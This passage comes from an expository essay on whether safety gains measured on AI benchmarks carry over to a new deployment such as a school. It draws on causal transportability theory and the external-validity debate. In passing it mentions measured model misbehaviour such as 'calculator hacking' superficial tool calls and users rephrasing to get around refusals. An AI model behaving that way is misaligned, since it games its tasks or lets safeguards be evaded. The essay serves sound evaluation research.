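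If testers do label the wording, they can put bounds on the school's gain before anyone looks at its prompts. The gain on direct requests there must lie between 7 points, if all are implicit, and 27, if all are explicit, so the overall gain lies between 4.8 and 12.8 points. The developer then knows that the gain is positive, though not its exact size, provided that no other moderator affects it.

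That proviso also applies to more elaborate statistical methods. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a target group of people would rate a system's answers when the available ratings come from a different source group, such as crowdworkers who skip upsetting material. One can re-weight the source ratings, or train a statistical model to predict ratings and apply it to the target group. The paper's method combines the two by taking the model's predictions and correcting them with its re-weighted errors on the source ratings. The result is valid if either part is good enough, which is what "doubly robust" means. In tests on simulated and partly simulated data, the method handled larger differences between source and target than existing methods did.

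But both parts assume that people with the same recorded characteristics, rating the same recorded content, would give the same distribution of ratings in either population. Guerdan and colleagues call this assumption "no concept drift", and it is equivalent to S-admissibility. An unrecorded moderator such as wording would introduce error into both parts.

### Prompts that the benchmark lacks

Re-weighting also requires overlap, which means every kind of case in the target must occur in the source. Suppose a quarter of the harmful requests at the school come with a photograph, and the benchmark is text only. The gain is 12 points on the other three-quarters, but re-weighting can't estimate the gain on requests with photographs because the benchmark contains none.

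Without further assumptions, the gain on the missing kind could be anywhere from −100 points (every answer goes from safe to unsafe) to +100. The overall gain is therefore 0.75 × 12 = 9 points, plus or minus 25, which gives a range of −16 to 34. Because this range includes both losses and gains, we can't tell whether the new model is safer at the school.

Data on the old model can narrow the interval without any test of the new model on photographs. For example, the school may have used the old model for a year and found that 40% of its answers to harmful requests with photographs were unsafe. On these requests, the new model can then gain at most 40 points, if all its answers are safe, and lose at most 60, if all are unsafe. The overall gain now lies between 9 − 15 = −6 and 9 + 10 = 19 points. This interval is half as wide as before but still includes zero.

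There is a more general bound, which requires no breakdown of the gain at all. The total variation distance between two mixes of prompts is half the sum of the differences in their shares, or the fraction of prompts one would have to swap to turn one mix into the other. Since the effect on any one prompt lies between −1 and +1,

$$|\Delta_T - \Delta_S| \le 2 \times \text{(total variation distance)}$$

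For the three kinds in the first table, the distance is (40 + 5 + 35)/2 = 40%, which allows the gain at the school to differ from the benchmark's 21.5 points by as much as 80 points. That limit is too loose to be useful, and it is still too low because the distance must include every feature that matters. Counting explicit and implicit requests separately raises the distance to 60% and the limit to 120 points, which rules out almost nothing.

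The bound is loose because it allows for the training to have opposite effects on the prompts that were swapped out and the ones swapped in. If the developer knows that the gain on each kind of prompt lies between 0 and 25 points, the factor of 2 falls to 0.25. The bound is then 10 points, close to the actual difference of 9.5. Most of the precision comes from knowing the gain on each kind of prompt, so a developer who publishes only the overall figure leaves out the information other people need to re-weight the gain for their own prompts.

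### Bounds from a causal graph

The ranges above took only a few lines of arithmetic, but finding the worst case by hand becomes impractical with more variables and hidden causes. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general method. A target quantity is partially transportable if the source data and the selection diagram imply a limit that the quantity cannot exceed in any causal model consistent with both.

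There are infinitely many such models, since a hidden factor could take any form. The method relies on an earlier result that reduces them to a manageable set. With two model versions and a yes-or-no outcome, only four things can happen on a prompt: the answer is unsafe with both versions, safe with both, repaired or spoiled. However complicated the hidden causes are, all that matters for the outcome is how common each type is, and how the types relate to the other variables. A computer can then search over these shares for the largest value of the target quantity. The search has two constraints:

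- The shares must reproduce the data from each source.
- Wherever the diagram has no selection node, the mechanism must be the same in source and target.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the answer is a tight upper bound, meaning some model consistent with the data and the diagram attains it. Running the search on the negative of the quantity gives a lower bound. For larger problems, they use neural networks to represent the mechanisms.

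The method needs no data from the target. In the school example, suppose the diagram says that only the mix of kinds and wordings can change. The four gains are 27, 7, 10 and 0 points, and any average of them lies between 0 and 27. So the training cannot have made the model less safe in any target that fits the diagram. (Like re-weighting, the method assumes overlap, so it does not cover the photographs.)

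Their own examples concern classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. In one example, the first classifier has error rates of 1% and 4% in two source populations, but it uses a feature whose mechanism may change. Its error rate is 49% in one possible target population, and the search finds a worst case of 90%. A second classifier has slightly higher error rates in the source populations, 3% and 5%, but it relies on a mechanism that is fixed in the diagram, and its worst case is only about 5%. Anyone choosing by source performance would pick the first classifier. More source data would not help, as with any effect that cannot be transported.

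In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask a related question: given what an AI system did in one environment, which actions can an observer rule out in a new one? They assume that the system picks the action it expects to have the best result, according to an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment.

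In the paper's running example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients have the first. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that puts everyone at the first level. The other 60% of patients have never been observed at that level, and they may respond differently because a hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. The 40% contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's overall advantage in success rate, and the rest could add or subtract up to 0.6. The AI's data therefore only place the advantage between −0.4 and 0.8, so an observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose.

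The arithmetic is the same as for the photographs. In the simplest case, where the action does not affect the variable that changes and the AI has no other information about the patient, their first theorem reduces to a short condition. The observer can rule out an action if and only if

$$p\,g > 1 - p$$

where p is the share of original cases that already had the new value and g is the average advantage of an alternative action among those cases. Even if the alternative always succeeds and the first action always fails, p has to exceed one half. Applied to a safety gain with incomplete overlap, the same inequality shows when the sign is certain. With a gain of 12 points on familiar prompts, unfamiliar ones can make up no more than about 11% of the target.

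Bellot and colleagues also consider shifts that an observer can describe only partly. They prove that if the observer knows only that the mechanism for some variable has changed, no action can be ruled out, whatever the system did before. Data on the new population narrow the possibilities. If 90% of the new patients are at the first level of blood pressure, the lower bound on the advantage of treatment 1 rises from −1 to −0.55, which is still too low to predict the choice.

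These theorems describe what a goal-directed system would prefer, and a language model's unsafe answers may not come from anything like calculating which result is best. The theorems also do not bound an unsafe rate. They are still relevant to benchmarks because they show how quickly guarantees disappear when the evaluator knows that conditions will differ but not how.

### Running both versions on the target's prompts

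A tester can often measure a prompt's type directly instead of inferring it this way. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, a tester can try both versions on the same prompt and see which of the four types it is. If answers vary between tries, the tester can estimate the type by running each version several times.

So if the school can supply a random sample of its harmful requests, the benchmark is unnecessary. With 400 requests, and answers changing in either direction about as often as in the first table, the 95% interval would extend about 5 points either side of the estimate, which is roughly as precise as the re-weighted figure from 1,000 benchmark prompts. The estimate would also be centred on the right answer, 7.2, even if nobody had identified wording as a moderator.

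OpenAI has tried something close to this with its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They compared the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Their baseline was OpenAI's published tests on prompts that had drawn bad answers in the past.

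Among the categories that both methods covered and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations gave the right direction of change 92% of the time. The selected prompts gave the right direction 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. This is good evidence that the prompt distribution matters for the direction of a change as well as its size.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they did about as well overall as a naive forecast of no change, since many rates barely moved. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model calls a search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

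To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which removes any difference in the prompts. Most of the largest errors remained, because the replay environment differed from the live product. For example, some tools behaved differently. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a selection diagram, these errors correspond to a node pointing at Y, so even a perfect sample of prompts would not remove them.

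The scorer can fail in a similar way. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes cases where the prompts stay identical but a new model writes in a different style, which the automated judge is biased for or against. A given score then no longer corresponds to the same true quality. The paper proposes checking, separately for each model, whether the judge's calibrated scores are right on average against a sample of trusted labels.

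Some outcomes also depend on the user, and testers cannot replay those. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) combine replay with a small experiment that randomly assigns users to models. Replay shows what each model would have written, and the experiment shows how users respond to what they read. Under their assumptions, the two together determine how well each model would do, and the much larger usage logs only reduce the error. One of these assumptions is again overlap, which means the experiment must include the sorts of answers that the replayed models produce.

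### When a sample is not available

Transport is still necessary when the target's prompts are unavailable, most often because of privacy. An outside auditor cannot read a company's chat logs, and a school may not want to share its pupils' messages. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute for OpenAI's private traffic by replaying about 100,000 of its conversations with five OpenAI models. For the three most recent models, the misalignment rates were typically within a factor of 3 of those in real use, even though the two sets of prompts were two to three years apart.

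The WildChat rankings of the models matched the real rankings moderately, with an average correlation of 0.57 across the kinds of misbehaviour. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, as in the others. WildChat contains very little of that kind of use, so this looks like a case of missing overlap, which re-weighting the chats would not have fixed.

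No one can sample future prompts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided WildChat's English prompts by date, by type of user and by region, and found sizeable differences between groups under each division. They then trained small models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. When the groups were different types of user, these models lost 88% of comparisons with models trained on the second group's own prompts. In one test over time, a model trained on the earliest months lost 53% of comparisons on a later month and won about 30%. These results show that a sample of last year's prompts is itself a source population, but they do not show that safety gains decay at the same pace, because the judge scored general quality and not safety.

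The hardest case is when the new model changes which prompts people send. In the first table's example, the mix for the old model is 40% direct, 20% role-play and 40% other language, and the unsafe rate is 36%. If half the pupils who would make direct requests switch to role-play when they use the refusal-trained model, its mix becomes 20%, 40% and 40%, and its unsafe rate is 0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 40 + 0.40 × 30 = 30%. The gain is 6 points, half of the 12 that re-weighting predicted, although the gain on each kind of prompt matches the benchmark.

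As with the biomarker, the treatment affects Z, so each version needs its own mix, but old logs supply only one. Replaying single replies has the same weakness. Williams and colleagues say their method may miss how users and models adapt to each other, though simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary trials. Jin and Syrgkanis likewise restrict their theorem to single exchanges.

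### Causal methods in model evaluation in 2026

Few evaluators work this way yet. In their survey *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) call causal methods "underrepresented" in the development of language models. Existing work mostly deals with biased judges, human preference data and logs in which harder questions went to larger models. The open problems they list include two that arise here with the implicit requests and the photographs. One is how to adapt sensitivity analysis to model evaluation, to measure how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. The other is how to bound the probability of harmful actions under untested deployment conditions.

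Safety benchmarks are further behind. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 rely mainly or only on the proportion of answers that pass or fail, typically with no confidence interval and no allowance for a different prompt distribution. They classified only 5 as testing for well-documented problems from other areas of machine learning, such as distribution shift.

Some of this vocabulary now appears in work on AI evaluation and interpretability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every trial state the population, task, organisational context and AI system to which its findings should apply, and what further evidence would extend them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar case for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They argue that if editing a model's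 internal activity makes it refuse more often on a set of prompts, this supports a claim about those conditions, not about new kinds of attack. They point to transportability theory to establish when the claim would extend further. Jin and Syrgkanis leave re-weighting to a different population of prompts outside the scope of their paper and refer readers to the same theory.

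## Can the required assumptions be known? The dispute over external validity

Transportability theory gives a definite answer once someone has drawn a selection diagram, the causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ between source and target. Critics in economics and philosophy ask how anyone could know enough about the target to draw one. Their argument has four premises:

1. The size of an effect depends on moderators.
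2. Populations differ in how common each moderator is, in how strongly it acts, and in which causes lead to which effects at all.
3. Re-weighting corrects only for differences in how common the moderators are.
4. Ruling out the other differences takes so much knowledge of the target that this knowledge may already reveal the effect there.

A researcher who accepts all four can either assume that the problematic differences are absent or study the target until the original experiment provides no further information. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi calls the first option extrapolation "based on hope" in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019).

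### Support factors

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright make the case for the first two premises. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that researchers and the public trust randomised trials too much, especially when they apply the results elsewhere. They write the outcome for person i as

$$Y_i = \theta(w_i)\,T_i + \sum_j \gamma_j x_{ij}$$

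T is 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not. Each x is another cause of the outcome, and γ is its strength. The treatment's effect on this person, θ(w), depends on w, the list of the person's "support factors" (their term for moderators). For example, a house may burn down because someone left the television on, but only if two support factors are present, faulty wiring and something flammable nearby.

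A trial estimates the average effect on the people who took part, which is the average of θ(w) over them. Good randomisation gives no reason to expect the same average in another population, because it only helps to establish the effect among the participants.

Some effects do carry over to new settings. Conditional cash transfers, which pay families if their children attend school or visit a clinic, have worked in many countries. Deaton and Cartwright explain this by listing what such a scheme needs. Parents must like money and not object too much to schooling or vaccination, there must be decent schools and clinics nearby, and the agency in charge must care about the families. Many countries meet these conditions. The list also shows where to expect failure, for example in a district with no clinic. But Deaton and Cartwright object to treating this kind of success as the default, so that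 the burden of proof falls on anyone who doubts it.

Repeating a study in similar conditions doesn't remove the doubt about whether its result will hold elsewhere. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that learns over many mornings to expect food when the farmer arrives. On Christmas morning the farmer wrings its neck. Deaton and Cartwright add that a randomised trial would have led the chicken to the same conclusion. The chicken had plenty of evidence but did not understand why the farmer was feeding it. A developer who finds the same safety gain on ten similar benchmarks but doesn't know what the training changed in the model is in much the same position.

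A new setting can also lack the causal arrangement that produced the effect. Cartwright and a co-author describe a Rube Goldberg machine in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. An experiment on the machine would find a real effect, but no re-weighting could make the result apply to a house without the machine.

For these reasons, Deaton and Cartwright think it is usually unhelpful to ask whether a trial has external validity, in the sense that "the same" result holds elsewhere. They say external validity in this sense is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a trial to be useful. It is not necessary because a single trial can refute a general theory, or show that a treatment works for somebody, whatever happens elsewhere. A trial can even help to predict the opposite of its result. In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, a reply to commentators, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) mention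 a trial of fertiliser on a sample of farmers. One farmer with a bigger harvest earns more, but if every farmer's harvest grows, the price may fall so far that they all earn less. Someone who understands the market can use the trial to estimate that loss.

Repeating the result in one more place also provides little evidence about the next case unless someone knows why the treatment worked.

### Differences that re-weighting cannot repair

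Khosrowi sorts the differences between populations into three levels:

- **Distributions.** A moderator is more common, or has higher values, in one population.
- **Parameters.** The moderator is present in both, but it changes the effect by a different amount or in the opposite direction.
- **Structure.** A causal pathway exists in one population and not in the other.

To show how the first two interact, he writes one equation for the study population A and one for the target B:

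$$Y_A = c + bX_A + g_A W_A X_A + v_A$$

$$Y_B = c + bX_B + g_B W_B X_B + v_B$$

X is the treatment, W is a moderator, and v is all other influences on the outcome Y. Raising X by one unit changes Y by b + gW. Re-weighting replaces W_A with W_B but keeps g_A, so it gives the right answer only if g_A = g_B.

In one of his examples, X is schooling, Y is performance in tests and W is supplementary teaching. In population A, the extra lessons help pupils to review what they learned in class. In population B, other pupils look down on those who need extra lessons, so the lessons lower confidence and performance. As made-up numbers, let b be 4 points, g_A be 2 points per weekly hour of extra lessons, and g_B be −2. Pupils in A have three hours, so the effect of schooling there is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 points. Pupils in B have one hour. Re-weighting predicts an effect of 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 points, but the true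 effect is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2. If pupils in B also had three hours, the populations would look alike and no adjustment would seem necessary, yet schooling would lower scores in B by 2 points.

The same thing could happen to the safety gain in the worked example. The training gained 25 points on direct requests and 10 on role-play, so b is 25 and g_A for role-play is −15. If pupils at the school invent more elaborate role-play than the benchmark's writers did, g_B might be −30. The training would then make answers to role-play 5 points less safe, and the school's overall gain would be 9 points instead of the 12 that re-weighting predicts from the shares of each kind of prompt.

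A researcher might be able to estimate g_B from existing records from B if they contain enough variation in both X and W, but only by assuming that no hidden factor influences both W and the size of the effect. An experiment in B that varied X and W would avoid this assumption, but it would also measure the very effect of X in B that the researcher wanted to predict.

Khosrowi doubts that researchers can often rescue re-weighting by adjusting for a visible feature that correlates with the hidden difference. Many differences in parameters or structure have no visible sign, and some, such as psychological dispositions, show up only in how people respond to the treatment. Even when a good sign exists, the researcher has to know that it indicates the same thing in both populations. In Pearl and Bareinboim's two-city example, language skill was a sign of age in Los Angeles but not necessarily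 in New York.

### The extrapolator's circle

The difficulty in the fourth premise is called the extrapolator's circle. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised it in the 1990s as an objection to animal experiments, and the philosopher Daniel Steel developed it in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Suppose an experiment shows that X affects Y through Z in population A. To find out whether X also affects Y in population B, a researcher could reasonably check whether the mechanism is the same, which means checking that X affects Z in B and that Z affects Y in B. But a researcher who has established both links already has good reason to think that X affects Y in B, and did not need the experiment in A.

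A way out of the circle must work even though the populations differ in ways that matter, and it must require only limited information about the target. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on inference from animals to humans, sets out the same two requirements.

The original study can also become redundant gradually. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, proposes that a successful extrapolation must answer the question at hand, be sufficiently justified, be accurate enough, and leave the original study sufficiently relevant to the conclusion. A study is relevant if a different result would have changed the conclusion or the researcher's confidence in it. These conditions can conflict because a more precise prediction usually needs more evidence about the target, and the more of that evidence researchers have, the less their conclusion depends on the original study.

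The school example can illustrate this. Suppose the developer combines the re-weighted benchmark estimate with a direct test on some of the school's own requests, and weights each by its precision. Using the intervals from the worked example, the weights would be:

| School requests tested | Weight on the benchmark | Weight on the direct test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89% | 11% |
| 400 | 45% | 55% |
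| 4,000 | 8% | 92% |

These weights are right only if the re-weighted estimate is unbiased. In the version of the example with an unrecorded difference in wording, that estimate was centred on 12 points while the true gain was 7.2. Combining it with 400 direct tests would give about 9.4, which is worse than using the direct tests alone. With only 40 direct tests, the developer would rely mostly on the benchmark and have little chance of noticing that the two estimates were inconsistent.

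Khosrowi considers Bareinboim and Pearl's method the most ambitious existing strategy and also the most demanding, because the analyst must know that one causal graph fits both populations. He adds that anyone with such knowledge could often work out the target effect without the source experiment.

Anyone who knows enough to carry a trial's result to a new population may often know enough to work out the effect there without the trial, but not always. If researchers carry a trial from Los Angeles to New York by adjusting for age, an unmeasured factor might influence both who takes the treatment in New York and who recovers. Then even someone who knew the whole causal graph for New York couldn't work out the effect from New York's records alone, but they could work it out from the Los Angeles trial and the ages of New Yorkers.

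Knowing the graph does not by itself make the reasoning circular. That depends on how the researcher knows that New Yorkers of a given age respond as people in Los Angeles do. The Los Angeles trial remains essential if general physiology supports this assumption, but the reasoning is circular if only a trial in New York could show it.

### Pearl's reply

Deaton and Cartwright make a related objection to Pearl and Bareinboim. The appeal of a randomised trial is that researchers don't need to know what else affects the outcome, or why people would normally choose the treatment. To re-weight the result, they need to know a good deal:

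- The features they adjust for must include all the real moderators, and only those.
- There must be overlap, which fails if, say, the trial took place in a period of low inflation and the target has high inflation.
- The same equation must hold in both populations.

They accept that Pearl and Bareinboim's methods are more general than re-weighting. But they say, citing the economist Seán Muller, that these methods also have to start from "a complete and correct specification of the causal structure", which trials were meant to make unnecessary.

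Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, agrees that trials deserve no special status but rejects this objection. A trial deals with the reasons why some people take a treatment and others don't, while transport deals with differences between populations. Researchers may know little about those reasons but a lot about the differences. For example, they have some control over whom they recruit to a trial, but none over why patients choose a drug. On this view, a researcher who runs a trial and then transports the result replaces one set of assumptions with another that is easier to defend.

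Pearl also appeals to the theory's completeness, which means that where its algorithm fails, no other method can succeed on the same assumptions. A critic who rejects the theory for assuming too much therefore can't drop an assumption without adding another elsewhere. Pearl thinks that Deaton and Cartwright's own proposal, to combine trials with other kinds of evidence, needs a formal language of this sort, and complains that they never say how to tell a valid combination from an invalid one.

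This complaint goes back to the 2014 paper, in which Pearl and Bareinboim give another reason, besides the wish to look prudent, why researchers list threats instead of stating assumptions. Anyone can describe a threat in plain English with a familiar story, but stating an assumption exactly requires a formal way to represent populations and their differences. By that standard, the chicken and the kite are threats, because they show that an inference can fail but don't specify what would have made it safe. The conditions for cash transfers, by contrast, amount to a list of assumptions in plain English.

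In their reply, Deaton and Cartwright recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's work, "albeit with caveats". They say the framework excludes causes that act on each other simultaneously, like supply, demand and price, and requires researchers to know what the populations share as well as how they differ. Their main caveat is that the theorems establish which facts must hold for a prediction to be correct, while Deaton and Cartwright are asking what would justify believing those facts. They expect the justification to come from a web of theory, observation and experiment that no formal system can replace.

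They are right on this last point. Completeness shows which diagrams would allow a transfer, but not which diagram is true. Pearl's example about recruitment also helps less than it seems to, because the assumption in doubt is about how pupils write, and the developer of a benchmark controls which prompts go into it but not how pupils write. Pearl is right, though, that these assumptions do not go away when a researcher leaves them unstated. A developer who announces that a model is "safer" relies on at least as many assumptions as one who publishes a diagram.

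### A mould toxin and a bed net

Steel thought that biologists had already found a way out of the circle. Aflatoxin B1 is a poison from a mould that grows on spoiled food. It causes liver cancer in many animals, but its potency varies because species break it down differently. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer. But many of them had hepatitis B, which is a major cause of the disease, so it was unclear whether aflatoxin caused cancer in humans too.

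Steel's method, comparative process tracing, has two steps. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animals by looking for the traces that each stage should leave. As Khosrowi presents the case, the chain runs

$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y$$

from exposure C to cancer Y. The researchers then ask where humans are most likely to differ. Suppose that this is at Z and at E, and that E is a bottleneck, meaning that exposure can affect cancer only by way of E. In that case, they only need to compare the species at E. If exposure changes E in humans as it does in the animals, nothing earlier in the chain has blocked it, and the researchers don't have to examine X, A, Z or B in humans. The last link, from E to cancer, they take over from the animals. They have studied only part of the human mechanism, so the animal experiments still contribute to the conclusion.

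The method has limits even in biology. It supports the claim that aflatoxin contributes to cancer in humans, but not an estimate of how many cases it causes. Reiss (2018) argues in *Against external validity* that the method requires too much knowledge, since scientists often accept that one thing causes another long before they understand the mechanism. Steel concedes that the problem is worse in the social sciences.

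Khosrowi adds that the aflatoxin researchers were trying to explain something that had already happened. People had eaten the toxin and some had developed cancer, so there were human data on both, as well as experiments on human cells. Someone planning a new policy wants to predict its effect. His example is a programme that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people use them for fishing instead. If nobody in the target region has ever received a net, the numbers of nets and of properly hung nets are both zero for everyone. No statistical analysis of the region's records could then show whether more nets would lead to more properly hung nets, or whether properly hung nets would reduce malaria. Handing out nets there would answer both questions but make the original trial unnecessary.

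He does think researchers could partly solve this problem by testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the region, or by asking residents and local experts what people would do with a free net. In interviews, people may be too optimistic about their own behaviour, or say what they think the researchers want to hear. Interviews can support the assumption that the mechanism is similar, but they can't show how much malaria the nets would prevent, so the trial is still needed to estimate that.

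Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, conclude that evidence of mechanisms is highly questionable as support for extrapolating a result but can be reliable as a reason not to extrapolate it. If residents say they would fish with the nets, that is a strong reason not to expect the trial's result. Several other things could still prevent that result even if residents say they would hang the nets.

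A developer who wants to know before release whether a new model will be safer at a school faces the bed-net problem, because the developer can't learn from the school's records how pupils will use a model they have never had. If harmful answers decrease after the release and the developer wants to know whether the training caused the decrease, the problem is closer to the aflatoxin case.

### Starting from the target

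Reiss reviews several other strategies for extrapolation. The simplest is to assume that a result holds elsewhere unless there is a compelling reason to doubt it. This works for results like parachutes preventing deaths or beheading causing them. With most treatments, there is some reason for doubt but not a compelling one, so following the rule would lead to many bad inferences.

Another strategy is to argue by analogy. If the source and target must be similar in every relevant respect, animals never qualify as models for humans. A weaker version adjusts for the factors that are relevant according to current knowledge, much as an economist might estimate what a new computer program should cost from its speed, reliability and number of features. This assumes that the factors combine in some regular way, and it requires results from enough different cases to estimate each factor's contribution.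 Field experiments are a compromise between the laboratory and ordinary life. Reiss warns that they can combine the faults of both, and that a series of increasingly realistic experiments need not converge on the truth about the target.

Sometimes the target can be changed to resemble the experiment. The US Federal Communications Commission did this when it auctioned parts of the radio spectrum using the rules that had worked best in laboratory tests. Reiss notes that this helps only with new institutions, and only where a close copy is feasible. A close copy is often feasible for language models. For example, a school that worries about requests with photographs, which the benchmark lacked, can switch off photo uploads. It could also restrict the assistant to English, but pupils who write in other languages would then be unable to use it.

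Reiss's deeper objection is that the idea of external validity makes researchers start in the wrong place. They establish something about a convenient substitute because they can do so rigorously, and only afterwards ask what it has to do with the target. He illustrates the cost with a simple model. Let q be the probability that the experiment is right about the substitute, r the probability that the result carries over, and p the probability of being right if one studies the target directly with the best available method. The detour is worthwhile only if

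$$r \times q > p$$

If p is 0.7 and r is 0.85, q must be above about 0.82. If r is below 0.7, even a perfect experiment is not good enough. The model slightly understates the case for extrapolation, because it treats the two routes as alternatives when researchers can combine them. But it shows why a cleaner or larger benchmark has limited value when the doubt is about whether its results apply to the school.

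Reiss proposes starting from a hypothesis about the target and asking what evidence it needs. Direct support consists of patterns one would expect if the hypothesis were true, such as a correlation between exposure and disease, while indirect support consists of patterns that would be hard to explain if some rival hypothesis were true. In his account, researchers justify a hypothesis largely by ruling out its rivals. For example, when lung cancer deaths rose in the twentieth century, some people suspected that doctors were misdiagnosing other diseases. A 1955 study showed that misdiagnosis could explain the figures only if the errors were about ten times as common for men as for women, which was very unlikely.

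Experiments on substitutes are still useful in this scheme. Vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, caused a very rare liver tumour in mice and rats, and doctors later found the same tumour in people exposed to the chemical. The animal experiments suggested a specific tumour to look for in humans, though they did not prove anything about humans. Because the tumour is so rare, there were few other explanations for the human cases. Animal results can also directly support the claim that a substance causes cancer in humans. Every known human carcinogen that scientists have tested adequately in animals has caused cancer in at least one species, so a positive animal test is what one would expect if the substance were dangerous to humans. This support is weak, because many substances might cause cancer in some species but not in humans.

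For the school, the hypothesis would be that its pupils will get fewer unsafe answers from the new model than from the old one. A gain on the benchmark directly supports this. Rival hypotheses include that the new model only writes shorter answers, that the scorer favours its style, and that pupils will get around its refusals by rephrasing. Adding more prompts to the benchmark does not rule out any of these. Having a person check some answers could rule out the first two, and watching what pupils do after a refusal would test the third.

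### What a developer can learn about a school

How serious the extrapolator's circle is for a safety gain depends on which facts about the target the developer is missing.

| Fact about the school | How to find out | Does this reveal the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Topics, languages, share of requests with photographs | Count them in existing logs | No |
| Tools, standing instructions, other models in the system | Read the configuration | No |
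| How many requests are explicit or implicit | Label a sample | No |
| How far the pupils' style of role-play weakens the training | Run both versions on their role-play prompts | Yes, for those prompts |
| How pupils react to more refusals | Give some pupils the new version | Yes |

The school can easily count the topics and languages itself and send the developer only the totals, which also protects the pupils' privacy. Re-weighting needs these counts, but it also needs the benchmark result, because the counts don't measure either model's safety.

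Structural facts are also often easy to find out, though they seldom are in social policy. The people who built the school's software can say how it works, whereas nobody can look up the mechanism that links bed nets to malaria in a particular region. If the software passes every refused request to a second model with weaker safeguards, the training may not make the pupils any safer, and an engineer could discover this without running any prompts.

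Parameters are harder to know, although they are again easier to know for a language model than for a social programme. The school and the benchmark use the same model, so if the settings and the entire input are the same, the chance of an unsafe answer is too. The training can therefore have a different effect on role-play at the school only if the label "role-play" covers different texts there, or if something else in the input or the software differs. In Khosrowi's terms, many differences in parameters are differences in the distribution of features that nobody recorded. Re-weighting could correct for them in principle, but someone has to guess which features matter, and the surest way to check the guess is to run both versions of the model on the pupils' prompts. If the developer can do that, the circle is not a problem, because a direct test is easy to run and better than the extrapolation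 it replaces.

Replaying old prompts cannot show how pupils will react to the new model. Before release, the developer can ask teachers and pupils what they expect. Their answers could reveal a serious problem, such as a trick for avoiding refusals that half the class already knows. But they would not show how large the safety gain will be.

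## How effects vary between sites, and how to estimate the next one

Deaton and Cartwright gave reasons to expect an effect to change from one population to the next, but not how large the changes usually are. Measuring them takes many trials of the same treatment in different places. Development economists have now run enough of these trials to give some idea, and the statistical methods they use also apply to a safety gain measured on several benchmarks.

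### Twenty kinds of programme

AidGrade, a non-profit founded by the economist Eva Vivalt, collected evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as deworming and microfinance. Vivalt (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, compared studies that measured the same outcome of the same kind of programme. One study's estimate fell within another's confidence interval about 53% of the time, and the two intervals overlapped about 83% of the time. If the true effects were identical and the studies equally precise, these figures would be about 83% and 99% for 95% confidence intervals.

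Vivalt also predicted each result from the average of the other studies. The median error was 52%, but the mean error was 311%, probably because percentage errors become very large when the denominator is close to zero.

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019), a presentation covering 635 evaluations, attributed only 9% of the observed variation in effects to sampling error. The median chance that one study would correctly predict even the sign of a similar study's effect was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The version published a year later gives 61%, according to *Generalisability*, a guide to the design of trials.

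The chance of getting the sign right depends on how large the average effect is compared with the variation around it. Vivalt sorted 57 programme-outcome combinations into thirds on each measure. The table gives the chance of a correct sign, with the number of combinations in brackets.

| Average effect | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69% (14) | 54% (4) | 53% (1) |
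| Medium | 77% (4) | 62% (10) | 53% (5) |
| Large | 98% (1) | 81% (5) | 66% (13) |

Only one combination fell in the safest category, with a large average effect and low variation. Most large average effects came with high variation, so a large average was less reassuring than it looks.

The sign of the effect was predictable at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, cash transfers on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. Deaton and Cartwright would expect this for cash transfers, whose support factors (the other conditions needed for them to work) are present in many countries. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, using one study to predict the sign of the next was only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

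Combining studies helps predict the result of the next one, but not precisely. Vivalt, in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us about...*, left out one study at a time and predicted its result from the others. When the prediction was 10 units higher, the actual result was on average 6 or 7 units higher, but individual results varied widely around that average.

### Who runs the programme

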